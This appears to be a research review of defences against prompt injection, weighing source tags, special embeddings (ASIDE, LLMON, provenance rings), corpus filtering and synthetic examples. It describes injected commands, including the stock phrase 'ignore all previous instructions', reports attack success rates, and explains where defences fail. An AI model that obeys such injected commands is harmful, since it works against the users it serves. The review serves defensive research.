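Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model learns more from text whose tag has been reliable in the past. Their tags were random strings, so the model couldn't know from pretraining what they meant. The experiment had four steps:

1. Give famous people made-up aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and write questions and answers about the aliases. The dataset covers 4,000 people, with six questions each.
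2. Fine-tune a model on these questions together with separate "definitions", each made up of a tag, an alias and a name. Definitions with tag A always agree with the answers, and definitions with tag B never do.
3. Fine-tune it further on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. These definitions are all true, whichever tag they carry.
4. Ask the model about the new aliases.

Nothing in step 3 rewards the model for treating the tags differently, and its training loss was essentially the same for both tags. But it answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had been marked with tag A. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the difference small but significant. Their main experiment used Pythia 2.8B and 20 random seeds, each with its own tags and aliases.

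The effect became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters, perhaps mainly because larger models have learned more facts rather than because they use tags better. A model can detect a false definition only if it has learned the relevant facts, for example that Socrates did not live in the UK. In a toy number task that required no outside knowledge, the effect also appeared, weakly, in a much smaller model trained from scratch.

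When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, the gap between tags A and B widened, but the model did better with a new tag, first seen in step 3, than with tag A. They say they are unsure why. Perhaps the model had mostly learned to discount tag B, although that would predict equal results for tag A and the new tag. When the model trained on all the data in a single stage, it did best with tag A.

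They have a partial explanation for the main effect. Each training example pushes the model's weights in some direction, called its gradient. If a definition and a question about the same alias push in similar directions, learning the definition also helps with the question. The researchers measured

similarity = cos(gradient of the definition, gradient of the question)

before the model had trained on any of the new aliases, and found it higher for definitions with tag A. Why the gradients line up this way is still unclear.

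All of this concerns what a model learns during training. A tag like this might help a model learn less from a site full of conspiracy theories, but it might not stop the model from obeying a command on that site when the page is in its input. The experiment did not test commands.

### Learning where a fact came from

A tag can also identify a source without rating it. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to cite the training document behind an answer. They continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 100,000 synthetic documents. Each document had its own ID and contained facts about two to four fictional people. They then tuned the model to answer questions about half of the documents and cite the IDs, and tested it on the other half.

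Putting each document's ID only at its start or end worked badly. When the ID followed every sentence, the model's top citation was correct for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly, but the repetition added about 80% more training tokens and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A single ID at the end did give reasonable results when the model recited the rest of the document before citing it, but reciting makes every answer longer.

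The overhead would be lower than 80% for normal prose, because these sentences are as short as "Isaiah Brown studied Graphic Design." One extra token at each change of speaker would add well under 1% to the length of a thread of 300-token posts.

Keeping each tag attached to the right text may be harder. Developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence, and Khalifa and colleagues found that the model then associated IDs with facts from neighbouring documents. They fixed this by preventing the model from attending across document boundaries. That fix wouldn't work between posts in a thread, because the model needs the question to interpret the reply. It has to attend to both posts and still keep track of who wrote what.

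### Markers in the text

The simplest tag for commands is a pair of markers around a passage. Such markers greatly reduced most models' mistakes in the SEAM tests with pasted text. But if the markers are ordinary characters, a fraudster can fake them as easily as a web address, by typing the closing marker and then a command. Special tokens are safer if the software strips them from fetched pages.

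In *LLMON*, Hind, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) built a markup language from six special tokens. An input can contain several labelled instructions and pieces of data, followed by a span that names the instruction to carry out. They fine-tuned two base models, each with about 3 billion parameters, on up to 2.9 billion tokens in this format, then tested the models on 100 inputs with competing instructions and on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The table gives scores out of 100.

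| Base model | Fine-tuning | Competing instructions | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 Micro | None | 4.4 | 61.5 | 38.8 |
| Granite 4.0 Micro | Chat format | 0.0 | 40.0 | 72.1 |
| Granite 4.0 Micro | LLMON | 84.0 | 43.4 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 27.8 | 65.1 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Chat format | 0.4 | 48.5 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | LLMON | 83.4 | 47.3 | 72.0 |

The markup doesn't seem to be what lowered the MMLU scores, since they fell about as much with the chat format.

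The gap on competing instructions is less impressive than it looks, because the LLMON training data included examples with distracting instructions, whereas the chat data was apparently just the ordinary instruction datasets in another format. Ready-made chat models, also without LLMON training, scored 41 to 43 on the same test. So models can learn this notation well, but the near-zero scores are weak evidence about ordinary chat training in general.

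The test also leaves out commands that a fraudster hides inside a passage labelled as data. Its distractors are openly labelled instructions, and the model has to pick the right one. Hind and colleagues give an example of a hidden command but do not measure the problem.

### Marks that nobody can type

Developers can change how the network receives each token instead of adding a marker to the text. A network first converts every token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it. Normally a token has the same embedding whoever wrote it.

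Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, give a word one embedding when it is part of an instruction and another when it is part of the data. The software decides which to use from where the text came from, so nothing in the text can change it. For data, ASIDE takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

Multiplying the old and new pairs term by term and adding the results gives a × (−b) + b × a = 0, so the two versions of a word are at right angles. The rotation also preserves the lengths of the data words' vectors and the angles between them, so "send" and "post" remain as similar as they were. The model can therefore reuse most of what it learned in pretraining, and the method adds no parameters.

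Zverev and colleagues applied ASIDE to six base models and fine-tuned them on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples, none of which contained attacks. For comparison, they tuned the same models with special tokens around the instructions and the data, plus a prompt explaining which was which. They then tested whether each model obeyed an unrelated command when it appeared among the instructions and ignored it when it appeared in the data. The ASIDE models scored between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points higher than the models with special tokens.

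It also reduced the success of injected commands, averaged over the six models:

| Test | Special tokens | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, inputs like the training data | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, other inputs | 45.0% | 36.0% |

On BIPIA's text tasks, the rate fell in all six models. But in the last row, nearly all of the improvement comes from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. The average rate for the other four models barely changed, from 50.2% to 49.4%.

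Zverev and colleagues also tested an earlier method, ISE, which adds a learned list of numbers to each data embedding. Outsiders can't forge that mark either, but on average ISE did little better than special tokens. With both ISE and ASIDE, small classifiers reading the networks' activations could separate instructions from data perfectly at the input. In later layers, ISE's advantage over special tokens mostly disappeared, while ASIDE's persisted. This suggests that even an unforgeable mark may have little effect if the network doesn't preserve it through later layers.

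The role probes of Ye and colleagues did not show whether the features they detected influence behaviour. ASIDE allows a more direct test. When Zverev and colleagues gave an injected command the embeddings of an instruction and changed nothing else, the model obeyed it almost twice as often, so the embeddings evidently affect compliance.

ASIDE requires software that can separate instructions from data. An email program can do this by treating every email as data, but a chat program can't when a user types a request and pastes a colleague's message below it. ASIDE's experiments also cover only single exchanges.

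### Hiding untrusted text from the answer

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, go further and restrict which passages can influence one another. Their provenance-aware transformer sorts tokens into four "rings": system text, the model's own words, user text and other trusted content, and untrusted content. Each ring has a learned embedding, which the network adds to the token's usual one. The attention score between a token i and an earlier token j also gets an extra term:

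score = (usual score) + B(ring of i, ring of j)

B is added to the attention scores, and it is strongly negative where the model's own words or the user's text would draw on untrusted content. Attention weights are exponentials of these scores, rescaled to add up to 1, so a B of −10, for example, would reduce the weight of untrusted text relative to other text by a factor of about 22,000.

Zhang and colleagues first tuned four chat models on 105,000 general examples to get them used to the new components. They then tuned them on 60,200 examples that taught them to ignore untrusted text, 24,079 of which contained an injected command. Three kinds of attack that the models had not trained on succeeded at most 0.05% of the time. Against models with the same kind of injection training but no rings, the success rates were as high as 17.8%. When the researchers switched off the attention term in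 the finished models, the rates rose to between 12% and 98%.

These results depend heavily on how the researchers assigned the rings. In both the training data and the main test set, they put only the injected command in the untrusted ring and treated the document around it as trusted. Labeling text this way requires knowing which sentence is the attack, and software that already knew that could just delete the sentence.

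A real application would have to put the whole document in the untrusted ring, where the model could hardly use it. In the boiler example, both the scam and the thread that the user wants summarised would disappear. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method suppresses legitimate content in this ring too. They report that the models other than Mistral-7B remain about as helpful as before, but they measured helpfulness on open-ended requests, which don't show whether a model can still use an untrusted document.

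The near-zero rates therefore show that a model can ignore text it has been told to ignore. ASIDE's results are less impressive but more relevant to prompt injection, because its models still have to read the data.

### What the inseparability argument proves

According to Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a network that processes trusted and untrusted text in the same way can never guarantee protection from prompt injection. They consider decisions such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool. Such decisions, they argue, may depend on what untrusted text means but not on how it is written. If s is the trusted text, and u and u′ are two ways of writing the same untrusted content, a secure model must satisfy

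decision(s, u) = decision(s, u′)

Their argument that no such network can guarantee this has three premises:

- Untrusted text influences these decisions, since a model that ignored it would be useless.
- The network has to infer where text came from using internal representations that look partly alike for trusted and untrusted text.
- People can write the same content in endlessly many ways, and training covers only some of them.

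For the second premise, they use a standard result about guessing which of two equally common sources produced something. Even the best possible guesser is wrong with probability

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the sources never produce the same thing and 0 if they are indistinguishable. Pant and colleagues compared the words in system prompts with those in 50,000 user messages. From the overlap they report, a guess based on a single token would be wrong about 26% or 27% of the time.

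A real model processes far more than one token, so the argument also requires that trusted and untrusted text still overlap after the network has processed the context. Pant and colleagues support this by measuring how far apart the two groups are inside Llama 3.1 8B. But groups can be close together without overlapping, so the measurement can't establish that they overlap.

The proof depends mostly on its third premise, that no finite amount of training can certify how a model behaves on every possible wording. This is true of nearly any system that learns from examples. The proof then goes from "cannot guarantee" to claiming that the equation fails for some pair of inputs. That doesn't follow, because a model might satisfy the equation for every pair without anyone being able to prove it.

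The requirement also differs somewhat from resistance to prompt injection, because a model that obeyed every injected command, however the attacker phrased it, would satisfy the equation.

The theorem also doesn't show how often attacks succeed. When Pant and colleagues tried five attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and an older Mistral model, both models refused all five. A bank might reasonably want a guarantee before letting a model move money, but a developer choosing between two ways of tagging text needs success rates.

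Pant and colleagues say their theorem doesn't apply to designs that enforce separation, such as strict limits on attention or outside software that decides which tools the model may use. They count ASIDE as an early example. But a design that the theorem doesn't cover can still be unsafe. Injected commands succeeded against some ASIDE models about half the time, and after the rotation, the data goes through the same layers as the instructions.

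### Tags from the start of pretraining

ASIDE, LLMON and the provenance-aware transformer all add their marks by fine-tuning pretrained models. By then the model already infers who is speaking from style and topic, so the new mark has to compete with those cues. If the pretraining text had included reliable tags, training would have favored using them from the start.

No large text model seems to have had speaker tags on passages throughout pretraining. In the closest case, *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model, with 135 million parameters, on only 10 million words of conversation between children and their caregivers, with a tag before every turn. The model preferred a child's real reply to a caregiver over a random reply of the same length about 64% of the time, compared with 58% for a baseline model. The study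 didn't include a version without tags, so the improvement may come entirely from training on dialogue.

In speech, *VITA-QinYu* (2026) includes such a comparison. Removing information about the speakers' voices from the first training stage slightly lowered the model's role-playing scores. Its score for staying in character, for example, fell from 50.3 to 48.6. The test measures how well the model sounds like a character and doesn't cover whose commands it follows.

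An "instruction" tag has no obvious meaning in pretraining, because almost no text on the web is addressed to the model. A tag that separates a writer's own words from quoted ones would make more sense. In the invented tiramisu figures, a forum request was far more likely to get an answer than a quoted line. If real threads are similar, such a tag would help the model predict whether a reply follows, so training would reward the model for using it.

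Separate embeddings for each kind of text could make pretraining less efficient. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) gave models up to eight copies of the same vocabulary and wrote each part of the training data in one of them. The models largely failed to learn that the copies meant the same thing. With eight copies, one small model needed five times as many steps to reach a given loss. The problem occurred at every model size they tried, up to about a billion parameters, but went away when all copies of a word started with the same embedding.

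A model with separate embeddings for instructions and data might similarly have to learn what "send" means twice, though Howe and Wingate did not study that case. They got around the problem by training normally, duplicating the embeddings, and then continuing to train. The models recovered within 2% of the original number of training steps. This suggests adding separate embeddings in midtraining, when the model already knows the language but has not yet learned to be an assistant. Nobody seems to have tried this, and ASIDE's fixed rotation may behave differently from copied embeddings.

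### Labelling trillions of tokens

Zverev and colleagues point out that ordinary web text lacks the labels needed to learn separate embeddings. Developers could recover many of these labels for forums from the code of the original pages. Most other text would need an automatic labeller.

The computation needed to label the corpus looks manageable. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and reading takes about two. A 1-billion-parameter labeller that read the corpus once would therefore use about 5% as much computation as training a 7-billion-parameter model on it. An 8-billion-parameter labeller would use about 38%.

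The labeller's accuracy is a bigger worry. Suppose 2% of passages are quotations and the labeller is right 95% of the time on both quotations and other text. Out of 10,000 passages, it would correctly tag 190 of the 200 quotations but also tag 490 passages that aren't quotations, so only 28% of the passages with a quotation tag would be quotations.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment suggests how a model might respond to such errors. When each tag was right only half the time, the model learned from the other evidence instead of the tags. When the tags were right 95% of the time, it absorbed false definitions tagged "reliable" more than true ones tagged "unreliable". So an inaccurate labeller may have no effect, while an accurate one may train the model to follow the tags even when they are wrong. If tags marked which commands to obey, an attacker would look for those mistakes.

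Some passages have no single correct tag. A forum member complaining about a landlord might quote the landlord's email, which in turn quotes the boiler manual: "Disconnect the supply before removing the cover." A single ring number per token can't record that the sentence passed from the manufacturer to the landlord to the forum member. LLMON's tag names can, since they allow levels such as an email within a post, but Hind and colleagues did not test nested quotations.

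For commands, a cautious rule would give each passage the lowest level of trust anywhere in its chain of sources. That would stop a fraudster from gaining authority by being quoted in a trusted email. But the rule fails when a user pastes their landlord's email and writes, "Do what this says." The user is entitled to ask for this, and the request turns the email from data into an instruction. A tag based only on where the text came from can't capture that change, so the model would still have to work out from the user's words how far the permission extends.

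## Can filtering or rewriting the corpus remove the confusion?

Source labels and tags add to the training text without changing the commands in it. A developer could instead delete the passages that teach a model to act on other people's commands, or rewrite them to make clear who is speaking. There are at least four kinds of text a developer might want to delete, and deleting the wrong kind could make the problem worse.

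### Four possible filters

| What the filter removes | Example | Amount | What else would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands addressed to AI systems | A hidden line telling AI readers to ignore their instructions | At least one page in 124,000 | Articles that explain such commands |
| Chatbot transcripts | A ChatGPT conversation pasted into a blog | Unknown | Human writing that sounds like a chatbot |
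| Quoted orders | "Open the gate," said the captain. | Unknown | Much fiction, news and court reporting |
| Imperative text in general | Recipes, advertisements, forum requests, exam papers | Probably some on most pages | Nearly all how-to text and most forums |

The choice matters in the invented tiramisu example because deleting a source removes its row from the sum and scales up the remaining weights so they add to 1 again.

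| Source deleted from training | Chance of answering a bare request |
|---|---|
| None | 0.23 |
| Quoted lines | 0.28 |
| Quoted lines and lists of prompts | 0.70 |
| Forum requests | 0.03 |

Quoted orders and lists of prompts teach a model that a command can appear in text without anyone carrying it out. If a filter deletes them, most of the remaining commands are ones that get answers, so the model becomes more likely to comply. Deleting forum requests makes the model less likely to comply, but it also removes text that teaches the model to answer its users.

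Removing all imperative text would do the most harm, because how-to pages improve a model's grasp of physical tasks. Requests that aren't phrased as commands, such as "it's cold in here", would also be hard to filter out. Removing conversational text seems less harmful on benchmarks, but they don't measure what a model would lose if it never saw people reply to each other. *BeyondWeb* (2025) estimates that about 3% of web text is conversational, counting FAQ pages, question-and-answer forums, customer support and audio transcripts. It reports modest benchmark gains for small models trained on corpora with 10%, 20% and 50% of such text, and the gains shrank as the share grew.

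Chatbot transcripts are hard to recognise. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a 2024 account of how the company built the corpus of the same name, notes that no method of detecting AI-written text is foolproof, so the researchers counted seven phrases that ChatGPT favours, including "delve" and "as a large language model". Their frequency stayed about level until early 2023 and then rose steeply. A filter based on these phrases would delete articles about ChatGPT and miss transcripts that avoid all seven.

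A developer could use only crawls from before ChatGPT's release, which can't contain its answers, but would lose everything people have written since. Filtering by content excludes unwanted text less reliably. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove documents with signs of a later date from the pre-1931 corpus for talkie, a language model. An earlier version's outputs still clearly reflected Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion-parameter version's included some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Chatbot prose has no marker equivalent to a post-1930 date, so a filter for it would probably miss more.

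### Why even the narrowest filter is hard

Many commands addressed to AI systems contain stock phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which makes them easier to search for, but a filter based on these phrases would also catch many pages that merely discuss such commands. Only 43% of the phrase matches that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl were real commands to an AI. To identify these, the researchers had to judge whether the text was giving an instruction or only quoting or explaining one, the same distinction that is difficult for models.

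A classifier that reads every page runs into the rarity of real cases. Suppose it finds 99% of the 9,676 affected pages and wrongly flags just 0.1% of the rest of the 1.2 billion. It then flags about 9,600 real cases and 1.2 million harmless pages, so the share of flagged pages that are real is

9,579 / (9,579 + 1,200,000) ≈ 0.8%

For half of the flagged pages to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about eight harmless pages in a million.

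A developer can avoid much of this problem by searching for phrases first and running the classifier only on the matches. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline like this in *Deep Ignorance* to find text about dangerous biology. The word search cleared more than 90% of documents without a further check, and they estimate that the classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, the phrase search leaves 20,350 pages, of which 48% contain real commands. Even if a classifier wrongly flagged 10% of the others, about nine in ten of the pages it flagged would contain real commands. But the pipeline would miss any command that the phrase search missed.

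The 1.2 million lost pages are only 0.1% of the crawl, so which pages are lost matters more than how many. A real classifier's mistakes would probably cluster on pages that quote a command to an AI and then discuss it. Those pages show a reader treating such a command as something to talk about, so the filter would remove some of the best examples of the behaviour the developer wants.

Even though these commands are rare, they could still do harm, because models can sometimes pick up a behaviour from a very small number of documents. But text extraction already strips out many of them, and a model that had never seen one could still obey an ordinary request in an email.

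*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) suggests that recognising injected commands is not the main difficulty. A simple classifier trained on the internal activations of the Qwen3-4B base model perfectly separated 300 injected commands from 60 ordinary queries at the first layer. Yet the base model complied with 65% of the injected commands, compared with 28% for the tuned version. The classifier may only have picked up on telltale words, since a similar test against harder examples scored 0.888 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

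The compliance rates also count against my earlier guess that obedience to stray instructions comes mainly from tuning. The rates come from tests of one small model against blatant attacks, and the base model may have seen instruction data late in pretraining. Still, tuning made this model less obedient to such instructions without any filtering of the corpus.

### What filtering has done to knowledge

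No published study seems to have filtered commands out of a pretraining corpus and then measured whether the model obeys fewer commands. The closest evidence comes from studies that filtered for other traits.

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about dangerous biology. Their strongest filter removed every document that a word search caught, 8.42% of the pretraining documents, without then running a classifier. The resulting models did much worse on questions about the filtered topics and showed no clear loss elsewhere. Even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, they had less of this knowledge than the unfiltered model.

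But when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it and did well. This is a serious limitation of filtering for our purposes, because a prompt injection is always in the prompt. A model can act on "send us your card number" without having memorised it, as long as it understands the sentence and has a habit of complying. It learns both from text all over the corpus.

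O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge, which a model can learn from only a few documents, and fails on general propensities such as writing toxic text. Acting on a command meant for someone else looks more like a propensity than precise knowledge.

### What filtering has done to behaviour

*Safety Pretraining* found that filtering alone can make models comply with harmful requests more often. It scored pages for harmfulness, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the corpus, and measured their compliance. Before the test, all the models were instruction-tuned with safety examples and then fine-tuned on school maths, which tends to weaken refusals.

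| Training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages, plus rewritten versions of less safe ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues in which someone refuses | 25.1% |
| The same, plus explanations of why things are harmful | 20.0% |

According to the researchers, the model trained only on safe pages could not respond properly to unsafe text because it had never learned what such text looks like. If commands work the same way, a model that never saw a quoted order would be worse at recognising one. But the two cases differ. A model should refuse a harmful request because of its content, while the only reason to ignore an instruction in a boiler manual is that it is meant for someone else.

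The same study also marked unsafe passages with a special token. The success rate fell to about 8% when the token was in the pretraining text, compared with about 30% when it appeared only in fine-tuning. This somewhat supports adding speaker tags early, although the token marked harmfulness rather than speakers and appeared at random points in each passage.

Filtering helped in a study of how models expect AI systems to behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on corpora that differed in what they said about AI. For one model, a blocklist removed 9.3% of the pretraining data. Two others trained on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total and showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of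 short scenarios.

| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% is close to having no preference. Each version also had only one training run. But the gap between removing text and adding it is large, and it holds for scenarios that the synthetic documents did not cover. Combining the filter with the good examples did about as well as the good examples alone.

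Part of the gap remained after instruction tuning and preference training. With good behaviour requested in the system prompt, the unfiltered model then chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. Adding the good examples also lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks from 49% to between 45% and 47%, depending on when the documents were added. The filtered model scored 48%.

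Tice and colleagues did change models' propensities by filtering, perhaps because their blocklist removed text about one recognisable subject. Commands meant for other people can be about anything, so a blocklist has little to search for. The test also asked models to choose between two written options, which is quite different from sticking to a user's task while reading commands meant for someone else.

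### Filtering words instead of pages

Deleting a whole forum thread because of one quoted order is wasteful. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, show that a filter can work on individual tokens instead. To keep medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, they either replaced medical tokens with a special "hidden" token or left them readable and ignored the loss on them. With the second method, the model still received the words as input but was not directly trained to predict them.

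For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to ability in neighbouring subjects than filtering documents. For the largest models, replacing the tokens was like cutting the computation spent on learning medicine by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering.

For commands, the readable version looks attractive because the model could still use a quoted order as context for the rest of the page. But the developer would have to choose which tokens to ignore, since training on a command's tokens teaches the model to write commands, while training on the tokens that follow teaches it what happens next. If the developer ignored the loss only on the commands, as in instruction tuning, the model would be trained less on writing requests but just as much on answering them.

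To weaken compliance, the developer would have to exclude the replies from the training loss. But most quoted orders have no reply, and the narration that follows them is worth training on. Forum replies do answer requests, so excluding them would weaken the model's habit of answering requests, which users want.

Token filtering also helped with later refusal training. Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. Models trained with medical tokens hidden refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained with document filtering refused both kinds at similar rates. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered models were mostly separating words they had trained on from words they hadn't. Commands can't be separated this way, because "give Marta the spare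 key" uses the same words whoever is supposed to act.

### Restoring the speakers

Rewriting can restore the missing information. If text extraction has deleted the usernames from a thread about a boiler, a developer could check the original page and write that marta_k asked for the wiring diagram and old_sparky replied. The developer could restore the quotation marks around a quoted post in the same way.

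Working out who replied to whom is fairly easy where a site records it. According to *Prompt-Based Learning for Thread Structure Prediction in Cybersecurity Forums* (2023), Reddit, Twitter and Facebook record it, but on less structured forums and in messaging apps such as Telegram, people often post without marking which message they are answering. Software then has to infer the structure. *Thread Reconstruction in Conversational Data using Neural Coherence Models* (2017) scored the possible reply trees for a thread by how coherently each one read, and chose the most coherent.

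A wrong guess about who is speaking could be worse than none, since it would teach the model that the wrong person had answered. *Wiki-Talkie* (2026), which builds a benchmark from Wikipedia discussions, uses a language model to repair threads where comments by different users have run together. Its prompt tells the model to preserve the wording, make only clearly justified fixes, and return nothing if it can't confidently tell the speakers apart. The same rule would be sensible for a pretraining corpus, but the surviving threads would be those whose speakers were already fairly clear, so a model trained on them would get the least help with ambiguous threads.

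Restoring usernames to forum posts should change how a model responds to a bare command. If forum requests nearly always came with a name above them, a command without one would more likely be from somewhere else, so the model should become less likely to answer it and more likely to answer a command with a name. The average number of requests that get answers would stay the same, but compliance would depend more on who was speaking.

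Nobody seems to have tested this by pretraining a language model on the same threads with and without the speakers identified. The closest work, *Conversation Modeling to Predict Derailment* (2023), proposes training a small model to pick out which earlier comment the latest one answers, before training it to predict when a discussion will turn hostile. That model doesn't write replies, so we can't learn much from it about obeying commands.

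### Rewriting that invents speakers

Most large rewriting projects have a different purpose and may make the confusion worse. *DocTalk* (2025) turns web documents into conversations, mostly simple questions and answers, to make models better at dialogue. *Safety Pretraining* rewrote a caption for a historical photograph of a lynching as a conversation in which a parent answers a child's questions. The rewrite removed the original page's command to sign in and post a comment, but it added the questions and answers.

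Text like this adds requests that get immediate answers and removes commands that readers were meant to ignore or act on elsewhere. By the mixture formula, both changes should make a model more likely to comply with whatever commands it reads. Developers still have good reasons to use rewritten text. In *BeyondWeb*'s experiments, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on a mix of web pages and rewritten text averaged 50.4% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for one trained twice on the same web pages. The rewriting model doesn't need to be large, since the gains levelled off above 3 billion parameters. The same method could preserve or restore speakers if the prompt included that instruction, but this would need to be tested separately.

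### Showing a reader who leaves a command alone

The results from *Safety Pretraining* and Tice and colleagues suggest that adding good examples could help. A developer could write documents in which someone reads a command meant for another person and doesn't act on it. A court interpreter might translate "Give me the money", and nobody would hand over money. A secretary might summarise a letter that says "cancel the order" and ask the manager what to do.

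I found no pretraining study of such documents. The refusal dialogues in *Safety Pretraining* come closest, but there the request is addressed to the person who declines it, and they decline because it is harmful. *Safety Pretraining* also replaces the words "User" and "Assistant" with people's names and with roles such as student and teacher. This is worth copying because it should help the lesson carry over to other settings.

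Fine-tuning studies have gone further, and they show that poorly designed examples can teach the wrong rule. In *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), models were trained to ignore commands planted in data, but when the planted command always came last, they learned to ignore whatever came last. If the user's real request was in that position, the model returned nothing. Putting the planted command at the beginning of the data in half of the attacked examples fixed this. Pretraining documents would similarly need to vary where the command appears, how it is worded and who gives it. They should also come in pairs that contain the same command. In one document it is addressed to the reader, who carries it out, and in the other it is addressed to somebody else. Without such pairs, the model might learn to do less of what anyone asks.

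The other mistake is to treat the command as absent. *SecOPD* (2026) trains a model on inputs with a planted command and scores each token of its answer by how likely that token would have been without the command. This makes sense for an attack, but if a user wants a colleague's email translated, the email's request to give Marta the spare key belongs in the translation. The model should use the request as text without acting on it, so the interpreter is a better example than a reader who skips the line.

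These defences also rely on information that pretraining text lacks. *SecPO* (2026) defines prompt injection as a problem in which the trusted parts of the input are already identified for the model, and explicitly excludes cases where the model has to infer them from context, as it must with an ordinary web page.

Synthetic documents can also fail. O'Brien and colleagues added false biology to their filtered corpus, expecting it to suppress the real knowledge further. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous topics. They suspect that the documents were too incoherent to teach a consistent falsehood but still familiarised the models with the subject. Thousands of stories about injected commands might likewise familiarise a model with such commands without teaching it not to follow them.

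The experiment would take little compute. Tice and colleagues got much of their effect by adding 500 million tokens of good examples, mixed with as much ordinary training text, at the very end of the run. After later training, that model chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they spread ten times as many examples throughout the run. A full run of 550 billion tokens took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so a final billion would take about 36 GPU-hours. The best time to start may depend on what the developer wants. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that starting 20% or 60% of the way through made models more resistant to one kind of attack when they generated text with a method that steers away from unsafe continuations. With ordinary generation, the timing made no noticeable difference.
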